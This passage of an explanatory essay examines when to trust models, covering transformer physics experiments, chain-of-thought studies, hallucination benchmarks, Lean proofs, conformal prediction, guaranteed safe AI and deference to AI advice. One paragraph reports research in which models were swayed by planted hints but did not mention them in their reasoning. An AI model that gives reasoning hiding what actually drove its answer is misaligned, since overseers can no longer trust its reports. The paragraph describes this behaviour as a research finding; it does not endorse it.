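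Next the researchers trained the model on the forces in 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five left out distance. When they gave another model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law.

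A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn enough about the board to tell which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on records of games, and about 90% of the moves the networks rated most probable were legal. They then trained a network to reconstruct the board from the record of moves. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same moves as the real one. To predict the next move, a network only has to distinguish between boards that allow different moves, so training does not penalize it for confusing boards that allow the same ones.

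The orbit test was arguably unfair, because the force depends on the planets' masses and the network could hardly have worked these out from the orbits. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The missing masses may explain some of the bad predictions, but they do less to explain the formulas that left out distance, since the network received the positions of both the planet and the sun.

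The failure also depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, which gave it a more suitable inductive bias. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the transformer experiment, also uses inductive biases to explain what such networks learn about the world.

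The experiment shows that near-perfect predictions on one task are weak evidence that a model has found the right law, since a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly yielded five very different "laws" of force. The transformer was small and had been trained only on orbits, so its failure does not show that a large language model would fail too.

### Whether longer reasoning brings more accuracy

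Reasoning models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who doubts many claims about these models, told Quanta Magazine that writing a chain of thought does improve accuracy.

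It is less clear that the reasoning in the text is what helps. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that separate the two:

- Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy.
- William Merrill and two colleagues at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
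- Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones in 2025, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

Kambhampati suspects that the extra text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the right answer more likely to come up even if the words are not a step towards it.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some of the sceptics' evidence. In a 2025 study, researchers at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple problems. Bubeck says that this was due to a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may be right, but he also said that it would be interesting to revisit the results, which suggests that this has not yet been done. The sceptics often study smaller open models, and concede that their findings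 may not hold for the newest commercial ones. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced the answer. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often did not mention them. Unfaithful reasoning seems to be much rarer without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports rates from 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched arguments between logically equivalent questions about whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina.

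Sometimes a language model's reasoning steps are correct but its conclusion does not follow from them. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year and contradicted its own reasoning by concluding that it was not. The journalist tried the same question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly.

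Reasoning can make an answer less reliable as a whole even if it makes each statement more reliable. The HalluHard benchmark tests models on 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that reasoning reduced hallucinations overall, but that more reasoning also produced longer answers with more claims, and so more opportunities for error. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning model.

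Suppose a model writes 10 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is about 82%. If longer reasoning raises each claim's chance of being true to 99% but the answer grows to 40 independent claims, the chance of an answer without errors falls to about 67%. As in the preface paradox, high confidence in each claim does not justify equal confidence that all of them are true, but here the model could have avoided some of the errors by making fewer claims.

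Web search reduces hallucinations more, but does not eliminate them. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A reader who checks only that a source exists will miss the unsupported claims.

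### Consistent answers

Asking a model the same question several times can expose an error even if nobody knows the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. But this test would miss an error that a model made every time, such as always counting two Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one.

Researchers can test forecasts in a similar way before anyone knows what will happen. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include these checks:

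- The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.
- Two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability.
- A claim cannot be more probable than something that follows from it.
- The probabilities of P and of Q must have the same total as those of "P and Q" and "P or Q".

Suppose a model gives a recession a probability of 0.5, a change of government 0.4, both together 0.3, and at least one of them 0.7. The first two probabilities should have the same sum as the last two, but they add up to 0.9 and the last two add up to 1, so the forecasts are incoherent. This doesn't show which forecast to change. Lowering the last one to 0.6 would make the sums equal whether or not 0.6 is a good forecast.

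A program that answered 0.5 to every question would pass all four checks without any information about the world. It would fail a check on conditional probability, because the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Adding checks therefore catches more kinds of incoherence. But a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, like the one who was 90% sure of rain on a dry day, so researchers also have to compare forecasts with what happens.

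### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has a stronger test than consistency. A user can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a program called Lean, which then checks whether each step follows by its rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If Lean works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if an unreliable person or model wrote the proof.

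An unreliable model can therefore be very useful if it has a reliable checker. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and the checker will discard the failures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean as its checker. Someone who asks a model for a stranger's birthday 500 times will probably get the right date at least once, but will have no way to tell which answer is right.

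The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every even number n above 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n".

This version is trivial to prove. Let p and q both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" condition is false, which makes the whole conditional true in formal logic. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. The statement should have required p and q to be prime *and* to add up to n.

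Less obvious mistakes come from the definitions. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, because they include no negative numbers. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else in Lean. People have to check that the formal statement matches the question they wanted to answer, and they can get this wrong. But this is usually much less work than checking a long proof, so formal checking still removes much of the risk.

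OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem did not have this kind of assurance at first. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used something like Lean, Bubeck replied that it reasons as a human would, and humans do not use Lean when they reason. OpenAI published a summary of the model's chain of thought, but two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary can help mathematicians follow the argument, but it cannot show exactly how the model arrived at it. To decide whether the theorem is true, they need to check the proof itself.

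## When to trust a finite model

Trusting a model means relying on it for a particular purpose under particular conditions. For example, a port might trust a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause, to predict dangerous water levels two days ahead, along the present coastline and with trained forecasters running it, without trusting it for anything else. Unlike a mathematician, the port has no proof to check when it decides whether to act on a forecast.

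### Why nobody can verify a model of nature

In the early 1990s, scientists often described their computer models as "verified" or "validated", including models meant to show whether nuclear waste would be safe under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. To verify a model is to show that it is true, and they argue that this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can affect the result. Proofs in logic and mathematics are closed, but everyday claims are not. Suppose someone says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. If it rains but she goes out because her mother has died, her statement was incomplete rather than false.

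Models of groundwater are open in the same sense. They need figures for how easily water passes through blocks of rock that may be kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure much smaller samples. Modellers fill such gaps with assumptions. As with Mercury's orbit, a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. A successful prediction does not prove the model right either, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel out.

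Hydrologists often adjust a model until it fits one part of their data, and then "verify" it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues say that the model usually fits the rest poorly, so the modellers adjust it again and the supposed test becomes part of the fitting. Even a model that fits all the past data may fail later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened, and none of the predictions had been accurate. Typically the modellers had either misunderstood the system or not foreseen how conditions would change.

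Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful for guiding further research. They are right that a model cannot be fully confirmed, but the same argument applies to every general claim about nature, so it does not help the port choose between a good surge model and a bad one.

### Fitness for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees that nobody can verify such models, and adds that even trying to confirm them is usually a mistake, because modellers know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. People can instead test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. Parker defines a model as adequate for purpose P in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve P. The type of use covers the users, their method and their circumstances. A surge model could be adequate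 for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in today's climate but not for untrained users or in a much warmer climate.

By this standard, a model does not have to be accurate in every respect. Oreskes and colleagues treat cancelling errors as a hidden danger, but Parker accepts them if they keep cancelling in the intended use. A model can also suit one purpose but not another. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

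The most direct way to test a model is to use it for its purpose many times and count the successes. That works for forecasts of tomorrow's output from a wind farm, but a model of how radioactive material would spread from a leaking nuclear reactor needs to be tested before a leak happens. Scientists can test such a model indirectly, on other materials released in other places. If the land there is flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor.

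Oreskes and colleagues anticipated part of this reply when they noted that a model may be adequate for showing that a waste store complies with federal regulations, while leaving open whether the regulations are adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good standard for judging data when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them. Both objections show that the purpose can be hard to settle. Once someone has stated it, though, asking whether the model serves it is much more useful than asking whether the model is true.

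### Results inside a model

Modellers often use the same word for a simulated quantity and the real one. "Inflation", for example, may mean a number in a computer or the rise in actual prices. Thompson and Smith (2019) warn in *Escape from model-land* that this makes the difference easy to forget. Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which people judge models only against other models and know every imperfection exactly. A probability calculated there can be mathematically flawless, but anyone who treats it as a real-world probability assumes, usually without saying so, that the model's structure is perfect.

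How to get out of model-land depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon learn the outcomes, so they can measure how good their forecasts are at each range. Current weather models are useful for days ahead, but a forecast for this date next year would be less informative than a list of past temperatures on that date. In "climate-like" tasks, such as predicting what would happen to the euro if Greece stopped using it, there may be only one outcome, and it may come long after the model is obsolete. For these tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts state how far they expect the model to differ from reality.

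One example of experts adjusting a model's probabilities is a 2013 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models gave a 90% range for the global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. They therefore raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Economists more often present a model's probabilities as the real ones. Many central banks used models with no financial sector, which may have made a banking collapse like that of 2007–8 impossible in those models.

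An expert's correction is better than none, but nobody can check the two-thirds figure before 2100. The physicists also used expert judgement, and their error ranges proved too narrow.

### Forecasts from slightly wrong equations

One might hope that a model that is nearly right will give forecasts that are nearly right. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, test this with an imaginary pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster calculates the next week's value as

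4r(1 − r),

while the true value, known only to an all-knowing demon, is

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

For a one-week forecast, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005. The table shows what happens when both start from exactly 0.3 and use each week's result as the next week's input.

| Week | Apprentice's formula | True formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
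| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week 10 the apprentice expects the pond to be almost empty when it is a third full. His starting point is exact, but a small error in his model has grown into a large error in his forecast, which Thompson named the hawkmoth effect. In the more familiar butterfly effect, the small error is in the starting point. Forecasters can allow for the butterfly effect by running a model from many possible starting points and giving probabilities instead of a single number. Frigg and colleagues tried this with 1,024 starting points. The apprentice's probabilities roughly matched the correct ones after four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so he thought the actual outcome very unlikely.

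They repeated the eight-week forecast for 2,048 different starting situations, in case the original one was unusual. The apprentice's probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of them. They also tested whether the four-week forecasts were good enough to bet on. In this test, the apprentice opened a casino that took bets on the number of fish four weeks later, at odds based on his probabilities. Nine customers each started with £1,000 and always staked a tenth of their money. One bet only on events to which the apprentice gave a probability above one half, another only on those between a quarter and a half, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had multiplied their money at least tenfold, although they knew no more than the apprentice. In 2,048 further trials, in which the casino started with £1 million, it always went bankrupt within 40 rounds.

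The apprentice's casino is unusually easy to beat because it builds no profit margin into its odds and never changes them, however much it loses. Forecasting the pond's fish is like forecasting the weather, and someone who compared the forecasts with the pond every week would soon learn how far ahead they were reliable. The example shows that a slightly wrong model can badly mislead people, mainly those who do not check it.

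It is also unclear how many real systems behave like the pond. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems are not structurally stable. But a system counts as unstable even if only some small changes have a large effect, and that effect may appear only after the period of the forecast. Frigg and colleagues call their general conclusion plausible but concede that they know of no rigorous proof. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have rejected it in at least four publications. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail, and claim that structural error limits probability forecasts *if* the model's dynamics are unstable. This claim is more modest than saying that nonlinear models in general cannot give useful probabilities,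 and it is easier to defend.

### A guarantee that survives a bad model

The port can use conformal prediction to get a guarantee from its surge model even if the model's equations are wrong. The method uses only the model's past errors.

Suppose the port has the model's forecasts for 99 storms that nobody used to build the model. For each storm, the port measures how far the forecast was from the actual water level, ignoring whether it was too high or too low. It takes the 90th smallest of these 99 errors as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 45 centimetres and the model forecasts 2 metres for the next storm, the port predicts a level between 1.55 and 2.45 metres. Ranges made this way have at least a 90% probability of containing the actual level, provided the new storm is exchangeable with the old ones.

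Cases are exchangeable if the probability of any series of results stays the same when the results come in a different order. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. Storms that grow stronger every year are not, because the strongest are more likely to come last. The proof of the guarantee is short:

1. With the new storm, there are 100 errors.
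2. If the storms are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
3. The new error is within the cut-off if it is one of the 90 smallest.
4. So the probability that it is within the cut-off is 90/100.

This assumes that no two errors are equal, but ties can only raise the probability. For n past cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the cut-off is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight past storms, the method could not guarantee 90% coverage, because using the largest error as the cut-off guarantees only 8/9, or about 89%.

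A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its ranges will be wide. The 90% is an average over all storms, so coverage can be much lower for severe storms, which matter most to the port. If nine storms in ten are moderate and the ranges cover 95% of those, the ranges could cover just 45% of the severe ones and still reach 90% overall.

Suppose the errors have been spread evenly between 0 and 50 centimetres, so a typical cut-off is about 45. The port then dredges a deeper channel that the model leaves out, and every error doubles. The errors are now spread evenly between 0 and 100 centimetres, so the same cut-off covers only 45% of storms. The calculation contains no mistake, but the new storms are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so more records from before the dredging would not help.

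The method works the same way for an AI system, since it needs only past predictions and outcomes. A hospital could use it to put ranges around an AI system's measurements of tumours. If the hospital bought a new scanner or began treating a different group of patients, it would need new calibration cases.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and co-authors propose a way to give AI systems guarantees that rest on proof instead of past errors. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe a guarantee with these components:

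- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system and its surroundings behave;
- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir with a surface of one square kilometre, and the specification is that water must never flow over the dam. In the world model, a flood brings in at most 120 cubic metres of water a second for at most 24 hours, and the fully open gates release 100. The extra 20 cubic metres a second can raise the level by at most 1.73 metres in a day. If the verifier proves that the system always keeps the water at least 1.8 metres below the top of the dam before a flood and fully opens the gates when one begins, the dam cannot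 overflow in the world model.

The proof is only as good as the world model, in which the gates open. If fallen trees block them, a flood of just 80 cubic metres a second will fill the 1.8 metres in a little over six hours, even though the proof is still valid.

Dalrymple and co-authors say a world model should cover the future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, deliberately overestimate the range of what could happen. The model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. For example, an engineer follows this advice by allowing for a flood of 120 cubic metres a second when the largest on record is 80.

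A generous margin protects against a wrong figure for something the model includes, but not against leaving something out, as Kelvin did with the Earth's flowing interior. The proposal also lets the verifier use several world models, or a probability distribution over them. Thompson and Smith doubt that anyone knows how to choose a suitable probability distribution over model structures, so this may not protect against omissions either.

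The objection is less serious for a reservoir than for many other uses of AI. Engineers understand reservoirs well and can inspect the world model line by line, which is much easier than inspecting a large neural network. They can also add blocked gates to the model once someone thinks of them. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict how they respond to the advice, and the specification would have to define harm. It is hard to see how anyone could yet write either well enough for a proof to be reassuring.

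### Track records and understanding

Most people who use an AI system have no proof that it is safe and do not understand how it works. They can still be justified in trusting its results, according to computational reliabilism. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed this view in 2018, adapting Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations. Evidence that a simulation is reliable can include tests, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. People trust pocket calculators on much the same basis.

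A model's track record shows how well it works only under the conditions in which it was tested. The port's surge model had an excellent record until the port dredged the channel. Before any storm revealed the problem, an engineer who understood how water depth affects a surge could have warned that the model would start to fail. Similarly, the network's almost perfect record of predicting orbits was no guide to how well it would predict forces.

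People can also have too much confidence in their understanding. Kelvin understood the conduction of heat as well as anyone of his time, yet he greatly underestimated the age of the Earth. Thompson and Smith insist that nobody should judge a simulation solely by how plausible its principles are, and they note that adding realistic detail to a complex model sometimes makes its forecasts worse. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists opacity among the obstacles to evaluating models, so for some models, relying on understanding is hardly an option.

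A good record is therefore the better reason to trust a model for the same task in the same conditions. But the record cannot show whether the conditions have changed in ways that matter. Judging that requires at least a rough understanding of what the model's success depends on.

### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

People may also trust an AI system when they have neither kind of reason. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also see an answer from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

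The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. Following good advice is sensible, so they used bad advice to test whether people would defer to an AI system even when it did not help them. In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and those who could ask for its advice declined 3% of the time. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

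These participants lost nothing by guessing, so the researchers also paid others 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, they repeated these terms before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

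The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. On these averages, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Payment made people ask for advice less often, 4.5 times instead of 5.3, and made those with access to AI somewhat more accurate, but they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where participants saw the advice without asking for it.

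In these experiments, many people accepted an AI model's confident answers on a subject where they had no evidence that the model was reliable. This does not show that AI advice generally makes people less accurate, since the low accuracy follows largely from the choice of questions. The researchers did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, it would often be harmless, because correct answers would be replacing ignorance.

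### Checks before relying on a model

The most useful check is to test the model on the task it will do. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to have GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 confirm their sorting of answers into real attempts and refusals. Both models were unreliable at this, so the researchers used their own sorting. The models' scores on harder-looking tests would not have revealed the problem. Such a trial can expose a bad model quickly, but telling a good model from a slightly better one takes far more cases.

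Evidence from a different kind of source also helps. Parker describes two scientists testing whether a new drug works better than an existing one. One tries it on animals and the other simulates how its molecules bind. Agreement between their results would be stronger evidence than agreement between two simulations built on the same assumptions.

Users also need to notice when conditions change. Thompson and Smith describe forecasting systems that display a "purple light" when the model enters a region it has never explored or its outputs look abnormal. This would not have warned the port about its new channel, because the model did not track water depth. But the port could have counted its misses. If its ranges cover 90% of storms, seven or more misses in 20 storms should happen only about once in 400 such runs, so seven misses would strongly suggest that something had changed.

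How much checking is enough depends on the consequences of an error, and Parker recommends more careful assessment where wrongly accepting a model could do serious harm. Suppose it costs a port £20,000 to close its flood barrier, and an unprotected flood would cost £1 million. Closing the barrier is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 2%. The model's estimate is 1%, so the port would leave the barrier open if it trusted the model completely. But if the harbour master thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is missing something important, and that the probability of a flood would then be 20%, her overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. This is above the 2% threshold, so she should close the barrier.
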